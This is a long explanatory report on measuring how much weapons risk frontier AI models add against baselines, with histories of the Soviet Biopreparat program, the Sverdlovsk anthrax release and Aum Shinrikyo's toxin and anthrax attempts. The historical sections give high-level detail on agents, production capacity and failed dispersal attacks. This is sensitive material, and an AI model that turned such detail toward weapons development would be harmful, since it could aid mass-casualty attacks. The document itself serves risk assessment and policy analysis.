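# State weapons programs as a baseline for measuring the danger AI adds

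## What it means to measure AI danger against a weapons program

Companies that develop large AI models test them, usually before release, for abilities that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network. A model with such an ability adds danger only to the extent that someone can do more harm with it than without it. Long before the model existed, people could read textbooks, search the web, hire chemists and buy hacking tools, and a few governments have run weapons programs with thousands of staff. Any claim about a model's danger therefore depends on a comparison with what people could do without it, even if that comparison is unstated.

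How dangerous a model appears depends on who the evaluator assumes will use it. Suppose a model can explain advanced laboratory work about as well as a good doctoral student. A state weapons laboratory already employs people with doctorates, so it gains little from the model. Five people with undergraduate degrees and a rented building lack that expertise, and access to the model may determine whether their project continues. An evaluator who has the state laboratory in mind will report that the model is nearly harmless, while one who has the five people in mind will report a serious danger, even though both may have measured accurately.

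Company policies, and recently laws, attach duties to the results of such measurements. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, that require developers to mitigate catastrophic risks. The laws count a risk as catastrophic if it contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. These thresholds define how bad the outcome must be, but a developer still has to work out how much its model contributes and what to compare it with.

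### The terms

*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline, while absolute risk is the total. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that marginal risk is usually easier to estimate because catastrophes are rare and the evidence on their absolute probability is poor, but a comparison can be informative even when both sides of it are uncertain. If the chance of an attack in some year were 1 percent without a model and 1.5 percent with it, the absolute risk would be 1.5 percent and the marginal risk half a percentage point.

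The *baseline* is the situation without the model. A usable baseline specifies the actors, their tools and the date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023." Williams and colleagues list other candidates, including human performance on a task, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. There is considerable dispute over which dates and rivals to use, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that developers use inconsistent baselines. Baselines also often leave out the actor. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes company thresholds that do not specify whether the model's user is a beginner or an expert, since a company that never tests its model with experts may underestimate the risk.

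*Uplift* is how much using an AI model increases an actor's ability to cause harm. Researchers measure it with controlled trials that compare how a group with the model and a group without it perform on the same task. These trials do not determine how much uplift should count. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks down a company policy that sets its limit at "material uplift" without defining "material". Uplift also differs from marginal risk because it leaves out how many such actors exist and whether any of them want to do harm. A model might greatly improve the average chemistry teacher's knowledge of poisons but add almost no risk if chemistry teachers do not want to poison anyone.

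A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability, set in advance, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A *safety framework* is a company's published policy, which sets its capability thresholds and its response to each. The first frameworks appeared in late 2023. More than a dozen developers had one by June 2025, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the large developers.

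Some older industries limit the risk itself. The US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) cite this rule as an example for AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) examined how AI companies might adopt such limits and observed that they had instead defined their thresholds by what a model can do. This is largely because aviation has failure records and well-understood ways of failing, and AI has little of either, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains. Companies therefore use capability thresholds in place of risk estimates that nobody can yet make with confidence. Whoever words such a threshold ("significantly help people with basic training", say)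 also chooses an actor and a baseline.

### How marginal risk entered AI policy

Regulators used the idea before anyone applied it to AI. European transport rules include a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art.

The idea of measuring AI's added risk against a baseline entered AI policy through a dispute over open models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone can then copy the model, alter it and run it unobserved. Some policymakers wanted to restrict such releases. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, responded that the critical question was how much risk open models add relative to closed models or existing technologies.

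*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing how much risk open models add. An analyst names the threat, describes the risk and defenses that exist without open models, and then looks for evidence of added risk. The analyst next estimates how easily new defenses could counter that added risk and states what remains uncertain. Without these steps, an analyst can mistake existing risk for added risk. For example, open language models can produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the procedure and judged the analysis incomplete in six. This did not make the six studies wrong, but it meant that none of them, on its own, showed an increase in risk.

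In that paper, Kapoor and colleagues wanted the analyst to state who the malicious actors are and what resources they have, because an individual hacker and a state-sponsored team will work differently. This requirement matters a great deal for weapons. The researchers also applied their procedure and found in early 2024 that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. Such findings go out of date quickly. Anterola and colleagues collect results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from August 2024, completed the attack in none of ten tries, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, completed it in six of ten.

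The US government adopted the approach in July 2024, in a report on open models by its telecommunications agency, NTIA. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, the risk from other technology such as search engines, and the risk from open models already in circulation. The agency conceded that risks meeting all of these conditions are hard to assess, because most of the evidence comes from models that developers have already released. It also rejected using the method to justify releasing an unsafe model on the grounds that equally unsafe ones exist. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right measure for open models, provided that someone first sets a tolerable level of total risk, because otherwise small increases will accumulate unnoticed.

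The idea was first used to ask whether publishing a model's weights adds danger. Companies now apply it in their safety frameworks to any powerful new model, open or closed. This makes the choice of actor much more important, because the comparison is no longer between two ways of releasing the same model.

### Three yardsticks

An evaluator of weapons risk can compare a model's effect with what state programs can do, what non-state groups can do, or the worst anyone has ever been able to do.

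State programs have budgets, permanent staff, secrecy and protection from the police. One example is Biopreparat, the Soviet organization that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front. Non-state actors are sects, terrorist cells, criminal gangs and individuals acting without a government's resources. Their money and skills vary greatly. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists, while a novice has a basic technical education and no weapons expertise. The remaining yardstick is new harm, meaning harm that no actor, including a state, could cause before. Its baseline is zero by definition, so any model that makes such harm possible has added all of it.

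"Measured against a state program" turns out to have two meanings, and much confusion comes from running them together.

One type of test, here called *state as recipient*, measures how much a model would help a government's own weapons scientists. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had a threshold of this type, for models that could substantially improve the work of "moderately resourced state programs" on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also had a lower threshold for models that significantly help people with, for example, undergraduate science degrees.

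In the other meaning, *state as ceiling*, the evaluator asks whether the model helps anyone else reach the state's level of capability. The Frontier Model Forum has this test in mind when it cites low-skilled actors building chemical weapons "previously restricted to well-resourced states" as an example of heightened marginal risk.

The two tests can give opposite results for the same model. A model might be able to tutor a novice through work that state laboratories mastered forty years ago, but nothing beyond that. It would be harmless on the recipient test because a state gains nothing from it, but about as dangerous as a model can be on the ceiling test. A specialized design tool that saves an expert team a year of work, but is useless to anyone without the team's training and equipment, would be worrying on the recipient test and still pass the ceiling test. A company could therefore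 truthfully announce that its model adds nothing to what state programs can do, and many people would take this as reassurance about terrorists, even though the model could still help them.

Evaluators can make a related mistake with the new-harm yardstick. If they set the baseline at whatever anyone could already do, a model that gives a state's abilities to ten thousand strangers scores zero, because some state already had those abilities. This baseline misses the increase in the number of people who can cause the harm because it doesn't specify which actors it covers. The ceiling test is meant to catch this case.

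Current practice tends not to use the recipient test. Anterola and colleagues order biological scenarios by actor, from novice to state program, and place state programs beyond the scope of even the highest biological thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic. One defense of this exclusion is that a government determined to have such weapons has other means of getting them. But the exclusion is still a choice about how to measure danger, and it leaves any help AI gives state programs out of the total.

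### The formula

Murray and colleagues calculate risk as the product of three quantities: how often somebody starts down the path to an attack, the probability that they get to the end of it, and the harm if they do. Anterola and colleagues make the same calculation for each path to harm and add up the results. With one path for each type of actor, this becomes

*expected harm = the sum, over all types of actor, of N × P × h*

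where *N* is the number of attempts in a given period, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm per success. Marginal risk is that sum with the model minus the same sum without it.

A model can change any of the three variables. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) names each effect. "Efficacy uplift" is a higher chance of success, "volume uplift" is a larger number of attacks, and "target uplift" is the ability to attack bigger and better-defended victims, which raises the harm per success. Trials that compare people with and without a model mostly provide evidence about *P*, the chance of success. They provide no direct evidence about whether the model's existence will lead more people to try.

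An example shows how the yardsticks compare within the sum. **All the numbers are invented**, and chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The example covers a decade. An attempt is a serious effort to build and use a weapon, and the model changes only the chance of success.

| Who attempts what | Attempts per decade | Chance of success, without → with the model | Deaths per success | Added attacks | Added expected deaths |
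|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States, known weapon | 0.1 | 0.60 → 0.66 | 100,000 | 0.006 | 600 |
| Non-state groups, known weapon | 5 | 0.02 → 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.40 | 400 |
| Any actor, new weapon | 0.1 | 0 → 0.02 | 10,000,000 | 0.002 | 20,000 |

In the row for states, attacks succeed 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.06 times per decade without the model and 0.1 × 0.66 = 0.066 times with it. Multiplying the difference of 0.006 attacks by 100,000 deaths per attack gives 600 additional expected deaths per decade. Over all rows, expected deaths rise from 6,100 per decade to 27,100, so the marginal risk is 21,000 deaths per decade.

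Which row matters most depends on whether one counts attacks or deaths. The groups account for 0.40 of the 0.408 attacks added, or 98 percent, and a police service planning its next ten years would be right to focus almost entirely on them. But the new weapon accounts for 95 percent of the added deaths, and the groups for the fewest. Its 20,000 deaths are an average, based on a one in 500 chance each decade of ten million deaths, and in nearly every decade the new weapon would kill nobody. The formula doesn't settle whether to weigh such a chance at its full arithmetical value, which depends on one's attitude to risk.

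Ranking the rows by ratio would give yet another order. The model makes groups five times as likely to succeed and states only a tenth more likely, but the states' row contributes more deaths because each success there kills a hundred times as many people. The new weapon has no ratio because its starting chance is zero.

The recipient test uses only the states' row. The ceiling test checks whether the values in the groups' row start to match those in the states' row. Suppose the model raised the groups' chance of success to 0.10 and also raised the deaths from each success from 1,000 to 100,000. The groups' expected deaths would rise from 100 to 50,000 per decade. That increase is more than twice the increase from the new weapon, but the states' row would not change.

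In cyber attacks, frequent small crimes can account for most of the total damage. Anterola and colleagues estimate that the added harm from publicly available models at Mythos Preview's level is about $68 billion a year, with 73 percent of it coming from less skilled criminals using phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware. They treat the figure as a first-pass illustration and the split as a product of their modelling choices. Still, phishing involves a vast number of attempts and small losses per victim, whereas biological attacks are very rare and potentially enormous, so evaluators have little reason to expect the same measure to work for both.

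### What history can supply

Murray and colleagues first fill in the column without the model, using base rates (how often something has happened in the past), incident reports and case studies, and then have specialists review the numbers. In a small test of this in cybersecurity, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. Experts in that field, at least, know roughly what the baseline looks like. Even so, the estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage that Anterola and colleagues start from, $500 billion a year, has a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

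The records for weapons are thinner, and they are more informative about some of the three inputs than others. The history of a program like Biopreparat is evidence of what a state can build, with how many people and in how long. It is much weaker evidence of how often a state will use what it has built, since that depends on a political decision, and most programs never led to an attack on the scale they prepared for. Evidence about non-state groups is limited by the small number of cases. Aum Shinrikyo is informative about what money and scientists could achieve without a government behind them, but it is a single, unusual sect.

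Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk, but the bound is loose. In the invented example, the model multiplies the groups' successes by five. With five attempts in a decade, each with a 90 percent chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is still about 59 percent. An observer would more likely than not see no successful attack by a group in the ten years after the model's release, and might wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

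Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made such a calculation for individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic, using case studies, comparable events from other fields and expert judgment. Righetti assumes that AI enables an extra 10 percent of science graduates to do the necessary laboratory work and also helps attackers with planning. The yearly chance of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, and expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. The 90 percent ranges for deaths are 146 to 35,000 without the AI and 1,200 to 305,000 with it, so the high end of the range without AI is well above the central estimate with it. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimates were 2,000 deaths a year without the AI and 8,000 with it. Righetti leaves state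 misuse to a separate analysis.

Those ranges are wide, but they could be estimated because there are bioterrorism cases to reason from and science graduates can be counted. Anterola and colleagues, who worked on a threshold for biological weapons in general, judged the evidence too thin to support a number and assigned no values to attempts or harm. The column with the model has further gaps, because researchers can run a trial with novices but outsiders cannot run one inside a state weapons program. The 0.66 in the states' row would therefore have to come from expert opinion.

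A new harm has never happened, so history can't provide its chance of success or its death toll. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their procedure, which covers known types of misuse and omits "unknown unknowns". In the invented example, the row for the new weapon determines the total because the weapon is given a 2 percent chance of success. At 0.06 percent, it would add 600 expected deaths, the same as the states. Two careful experts could easily differ by that much, and no past case would show which of them was right.

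## Biopreparat: what a state biological weapons program achieved

Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons organization with a civilian front, operated from the early 1970s until 1992. It was part of the largest biological weapons program in history, so it is the obvious case for the state-as-ceiling test. The outcome of that test depends heavily on which of the program's results the evaluator picks. Biopreparat had tens of thousands of staff and could have made thousands of tons of disease agents in wartime, but it never fielded the genetically engineered weapons it was set up to develop.

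### A civilian cover

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the work was going badly. Zilinskas (2016) gives two reasons in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Most senior officers had come to rely on nuclear weapons, and Soviet biology was still recovering from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and whose views Stalin and Khrushchev imposed on Soviet science. In the early 1970s, most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology.

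Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, saw an opportunity in this. Genetic engineering was just emerging in the West, and he argued that the Soviet Union needed it for weapons because the Americans would surely use it for theirs. Several former weapons scientists believed that Ovchinnikov had little interest in weapons and mainly wanted influence and money for biology. He is said, perhaps wrongly, to have remarked that the Central Committee would refuse to pay for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing program, took up Ovchinnikov's proposal.

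*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the Central Committee's approval of the expanded program to the end of 1971. A few months later the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but provides for no inspections. The program violated the treaty from the day it came into force in 1975.

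The program had four main branches: the ministries of Defense, Agriculture and Health, and the new Biopreparat. Biopreparat could pass as part of the large Soviet industry that made pharmaceuticals and dietary supplements by fermentation, but it answered to the 15th Directorate of the military's General Staff. It managed a secret research program called Ferment. According to CISSM, a security studies center at the University of Maryland, Ferment aimed to engineer disease strains that had never existed in nature. The Ministry of Defense kept its own institutes in Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Biopreparat depended on the military for much of the rest of the weapons program.

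The program was classified more highly than even the nuclear program because it was about to become illegal. Scientists in the secret laboratories had to attend briefings where the KGB told them, falsely, that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that their country had to do the same. The scientists knew they were working on weapons, but not how the military meant to use them. When Leitenberg and Zilinskas later asked, they could only guess from talk with military colleagues, and many guessed that the target was China. Biopreparat's managers did not have the clearance to know either.

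Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989, was the first insider to reach the West. (Zilinskas dates the defection to March and Leitenberg to late October.) American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the program, without success. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed and promised to abolish it. Western governments gained access to the Biopreparat sites, but the three military institutes stayed closed, so nobody outside Russia can say when the program ended or whether all of it did.

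### Staff, sites, money and output

Most of the program's records are still secret. The main history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), relies on interviews with former scientists and managers, declassified American and British documents, and a set of Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 that came to light in 2006. Staff figures come from the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group. A financial figure comes from *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University who interviewed former weapons scientists in Russia, Kazakhstan and the United States.

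| | Estimate | Given by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 25,000 to 32,000, plus about 10,000 | Federation of American Scientists | A network of 20 to 30 military and civilian laboratories, plus Defense Ministry weapons laboratories |
| Sites | About 40 | Federation of American Scientists | Biopreparat alone |
| Sites | 40 to 50, plus the test island | Leitenberg | All four branches |
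| Money | $35 billion | Ben Ouagrham-Gormley | The whole program, over about sixty years |
| Wartime capacity | Thousands of tons within a year of an order | Leitenberg | At least seven or eight standby plants |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Someone who takes 40 sites as the size of Biopreparat will estimate the ministries' contribution differently from someone who takes 40 as the size of the entire program. The two staff figures may overlap, since the larger one includes some military laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists reports that only about half of Biopreparat's staff worked on new weapons, while the rest worked on cures and antidotes.

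The cost figure is the least certain. The Soviet economy had no market prices for laboratories or scientists, so any dollar total depends on the conversion method, and this one includes four decades before Biopreparat existed. It is still useful for scale. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts the cost of the American program, which ran for 27 years until 1969, at about $700 million, a fiftieth of the Soviet figure.

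Leitenberg's figure of thousands of tons is the plants' capacity, which the government would have called on if it expected a major war. The often-repeated figure of "hundreds of tons" of anthrax bacteria is a claim about actual production. It goes back to a 1998 New York Times report on Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, who left for the United States in 1992. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, the sociologist Lynn Eden writes that the Soviet Union produced this amount, along with scores of tons of "smallpox and plague viruses". Plague is a bacterium, so at least part of the claim was garbled before it was printed.

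Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), shaped the public picture of the program more than any other source, but it needs to be used carefully. Alibek described plans to put biological agents on intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg reports that no evidence has turned up of a Soviet biological warhead for such a missile. The memoir's subtitle also calls Alibek "the Man Who Ran It", though he was only second in command of Biopreparat and did not run the military branch. Zilinskas's point about clearances also applies to Alibek, who could know a great deal about Biopreparat's laboratories at first hand but had to learn about stockpiles and war plans mostly from others. The same is true of the other Biopreparat witnesses on whom the 2012 history draws, though that history could at least compare many accounts with one another.

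### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

One event in the program's history left evidence that outsiders could check. In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected an accident at Compound 19, a military biological facility in the city. As late as 1988, when Soviet physicians presented their case in the United States, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues found the meat explanation plausible but wanted more evidence.

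Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues went to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993 to investigate the anthrax outbreak, and published their findings in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team took a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families and checked it against gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies and surviving hospital lists. They also interviewed survivors and the relatives and friends of the dead to learn where each victim had been in early April 1979.

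The team then mapped the 66 victims they could locate, including some survivors. Sixty had been in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages farther out along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. Five of the victims normally lived and worked elsewhere, but had attended military reserve classes next to Compound 19 that began on Monday, April 2. According to airport weather records, the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but rarely during the rest of the month. Contaminated meat would not have caused cases in a straight line downwind of the compound. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the military facility on April 2.

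They counted 66 deaths and 11 survivors. The 66 are the 68 people on the official list, minus three whose preserved tissue did not support the diagnosis, plus one unidentified man. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* mentions higher counts from witnesses, who spoke of about 105 deaths, and from an article that gave as many as a thousand. A toll of a thousand is hard to believe, because the separate records the team found listed almost entirely the same people. For example, 46 of the 48 people recorded as dead on hospital lists were also on the official list. A toll somewhat above 66 remains possible, because the team did no interviews inside Compound 19, where about 5,000 people lived.

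The cause of the escape is less certain than its place and date. In the usual account, workers removed a clogged filter and nobody replaced it. Meselson and colleagues did not settle the cause or what the facility was doing at the time. Zilinskas describes the facility as a plant for producing agents to fill weapons, and says the military moved this work to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan after the accident.

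The political scientist Jacques Hymans, reviewing Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book in the Eden and colleagues roundtable, writes that the release might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown toward the town. That estimate looks too high. Between 1 and 2 percent of the workers at a ceramics factory in the path of the cloud fell ill. If everyone in Sverdlovsk had inhaled the same dose, that rate would give 12,000 to 24,000 cases, and a narrow cloud would not have reached everyone. A death toll in the hundreds or low thousands is easier to defend, and would still have made the release one of the worst biological accidents on record.

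### Results after twenty years

The program reached industrial scale. Leitenberg writes that by 1990 it had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them, and that its standby plants were ready to start production if ordered to in wartime. The program also kept its work secret for a long time. Western agencies were suspicious, especially after Sverdlovsk, but no insider confirmed their suspicions until 1989, about 17 years after the expansion began.

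Progress on the weapons themselves was slow. Zilinskas lists nine agents from before 1972 and fifteen from after. Four of the fifteen cause livestock diseases, and most of the rest were on the earlier list, so two decades of work added only four new human diseases. Even a familiar agent could take decades to develop. Soviet scientists had studied anthrax as a weapon since the late 1920s, but according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, they did not have a finished production process at Stepnogorsk until the early 1980s and began large-scale tests of the resulting weapon only late in that decade.

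The main goal of the expansion was to make better weapons through genetic engineering, and the program fell short of it. Leitenberg found that the stockpile in 1990 still consisted entirely of genetically unmodified strains. Zilinskas is more impressed by the research. He writes that Soviet scientists enhanced several pathogens in the laboratory, and that some of their most ambitious work was well advanced when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The two accounts are compatible, because an enhanced strain still has to be developed into a weapon, but they support different forecasts. If the work had stalled, another ten years might have changed little, but if it only ran out of time, a state that started today with better tools could be expected to finish it.

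The aircraft meant to carry the weapons could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, although the United States was the rival that worried Soviet planners most. Leitenberg infers that the targets would have been in Europe and China. The Soviet Union never used any of the weapons the expanded program produced.

### Why the program did not achieve more

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation begins with *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by practice and from colleagues and that written instructions do not convey, such as how to ride a bicycle. Her article *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) sets out the argument and disputes the common belief that knowledge of biological weapons passes easily from one group to another. She developed the argument in her 2014 book.

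Biological weapons depend on this kind of skill more than nuclear weapons do, she argues, because they consist of living things. Uranium behaves predictably, and the hard part is getting enough of it. Microbes are easier to get, but they change, die and react to small differences in handling, and someone who has learned to work with one may have to start again with the next. In a large project, the knowledge is also spread over many people. Even the American nuclear program, which was well documented, had trouble in the early 2000s when it needed to make a foam material for Trident warheads again after the specialists had retired.

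If skill passes between people, the way an organization arranges its people affects how well skill spreads. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds that the Soviet program did almost everything wrong here. Its institutes were far apart, and the authorities avoided direct links between them so that nobody would learn too much. As a result, teams repeatedly failed when they had to take over another team's work and do it on a larger scale. Managers punished failure, so scientists falsified results. The Communist Party and the KGB had representatives in every facility, and central planning left laboratories short of supplies. Some directors found ways around these problems and did good work, but their improvements rarely spread to other institutes. Secrecy, which the treaty had made unavoidable, made each of these problems worse. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study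 of a former production site in Kazakhstan, likewise concludes that money, recipes and equipment are not enough to produce a weapon without the accumulated experience of the people who use them.

Much of this is convincing. The Soviet Union had the money, the microbes and the published science, and still did not begin large-scale tests of its new anthrax weapon until the late 1980s. But the program also produced a great deal, which it should not have done if it did everything wrong. Hymans makes this point in the Eden and colleagues roundtable and suggests that the program's size and fragmentation may have helped by giving scientists room to work out of Moscow's sight. Scientists in Iraq's much smaller program could not hide from Saddam Hussein. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that Soviet scientists were never autonomous, and that the program succeeded where individual directors and politicians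 managed to overcome the obstacles. One country's history cannot settle this, because too many things went wrong at once. The damage that Lysenko had done to Soviet genetics, for example, would have slowed the work even under excellent management.

Another objection, from Hymans, is that the book never says clearly when a program has succeeded. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points to a footnote that defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered, and says that both the Soviet Union and the United States met this standard. By that definition, the Soviet program failed only relative to its budget and ambitions. Armies want weapons that have predictable effects and spare their own troops, but a weapon that doesn't meet those requirements may still kill many civilians. The book does not claim that biological weapons hardly work.

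### What the program offers as a baseline

If the need for tacit knowledge and bad management held the Soviet program back, it matters whether an AI model can help overcome them. In a podcast summarized by George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that AI does not remove the knowledge barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. She said this in January 2024, AI tools have changed a great deal since, and her claim needs checking against each bottleneck separately.

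Information was the easiest thing for the Soviet program to get. Its scientists learned from captured Japanese researchers, two publications by the American bacteriologist Theodor Rosebury, and documents that the US Defense Department had carelessly released. An AI model that only repeated published facts would have added little. One that could tutor scientists in molecular biology might have helped much more in 1972, when a generation of microbiologists had not learned the subject. That gap remains for groups without trained biologists, though not for states with modern universities.

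Whether AI could replace skilled labor is disputed. According to the reviewer Philip Egert, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes between skills that an expert could put into words if asked and skills that nobody can fully describe. A model that answers follow-up questions and helps interpret a failed experiment could plausibly stand in for the expert with the first kind. It has much less to offer with the second, which people learn by working alongside each other for months or years. Experiments are needed to determine how much laboratory work requires each kind of skill, because this can't be determined from the Soviet record.

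An AI model would help least with materials and testing. The Soviet state had standby factories, aircraft and an island for testing weapons, none of which a person with a computer has. This is one reason a model could bring a small group close to a state's knowledge but still leave it far from a state's capability.

AI's effect on organization is harder to judge. A model cannot stop officials from punishing people who report bad news or make a planned economy deliver supplies on time. But much of the Soviet difficulty came from keeping specialists apart, and a model can supply knowledge from another specialty without another person learning the secret. AI could therefore reduce how much secrecy hinders a covert program, though nobody has shown this in practice. This would help both states and non-state groups, and a test that gives individual novices a laboratory task would not detect it.

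"As capable as Biopreparat" is therefore a poor description of a single level of capability. It could mean releasing a known agent that kills dozens of people, as the military plant in Sverdlovsk did by accident, or having 13 tested agents with working means of delivery. It could also mean having factories that can produce thousands of tons within a year, or even having engineered weapons, which the program wanted but never fielded. Each requires different people, equipment and amounts of time, so a model might help with one but not another. Biopreparat also could not have done all of them alone, because the production plant in Sverdlovsk and the test island belonged to the Ministry of Defense.

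The term "state program" is no more precise. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, Iraq's program had about a hundred people and spent twenty years producing bombs that would have destroyed most of their contents. South Africa spent twelve years and more than $30 million and ended up with poisons for assassinations, although Hymans notes that this was mainly what its government had wanted. Fairly modest help from a model might bring a well-funded group up to the level Iraq achieved, but the same help would do very little to bring it up to the Soviet Union's level in 1990.

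The difference matters for any threshold based on what states can do. The Sverdlovsk accident killed 66 people by the most careful count, which exceeds the 50 deaths or serious injuries that California and New York law use as the threshold for a catastrophe. A group that used an AI model to cause the same harm deliberately would meet that legal threshold with a tiny fraction of the Soviet program's capability.

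## Aum Shinrikyo: what a wealthy group without a state achieved

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect that spent five years trying to make biological and chemical weapons. As far as anyone knows, its biological weapons killed nobody. Its sarin, a nerve agent, killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and thirteen on the Tokyo subway in 1995. *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) describes the sect as the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services and policy makers, so much of the thinking about non-state groups rests on one very unusual example.

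Most of what outsiders know about the weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, began interviewing former leaders of the sect in 2008, many of them on death row in Tokyo. The prison limited visits to an hour and allowed no recordings, and Seiichi Endo, who had run the biological program, would not talk. Danzig and colleagues think many of the prisoners answered honestly, but caution that their memories had gaps and that they had their own points of view.

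### Members, money and scientists

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. The group had 1,300 members when it took the name Aum Shinrikyo in 1987 and about 4,000 at the end of 1989. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, writes that it had about 10,000 members in Japan in 1995 and tens of thousands more followers in Russia. Accounts of the sect's size differ mainly because some include the Russian followers.

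Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, also cites a US Senate estimate that the sect had more than $1 billion in 1995. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which published Bleek's review, gives a range of $300 million to $1 billion. Both estimates cover all the sect's assets, and nobody has a reliable total for its weapons spending. The largest known weapons expense was a chemical plant that cost an estimated $30 million including its contents, roughly what South Africa's government spent on its whole biological program.

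Aum had few scientists, and they were young. Endo had trained in veterinary science and then studied viruses as a graduate student. Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. Hideo Murai, who oversaw most of the technical projects, had studied physics and worked in a steel company's research department, and Tomomasa Nakagawa was a newly qualified doctor. They knew far more than novices, but they had to learn about weapons from the open literature.

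The sect turned violent before it had any unusual weapons. In 1989 its leaders murdered a member who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. In February 1990 Asahara and two dozen followers ran for parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, and Asahara received 1,783 votes out of roughly half a million. He decided the public was not worth saving and ordered Endo and others to obtain botulinum toxin, an extremely potent natural poison.

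### The biological program, 1990 to 1995

Between March and July 1990, the sect produced a huge volume of liquid that was supposed to contain the toxin and released it 20 to 40 times. The targets included two US naval bases, Tokyo's main international airport and the parliament building. Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside the sect noticed the attacks. In October police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The others expected a raid and destroyed all traces of the weapons work.

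Endo started again in 1992, this time with anthrax. In the summer of 1993 the sect sprayed it from one of its own buildings in Tokyo and then from trucks. Neighbors complained about the smell. Bleek reports that some birds and pets may have died, but that no people did. Later analysis showed that the strain was a harmless one used in animal vaccines. Two former leaders told Danzig that everyone involved had known this but believed Endo could make it deadly. The sect's last biological attack, at a Tokyo subway station on March 15, 1995, also had no effect.

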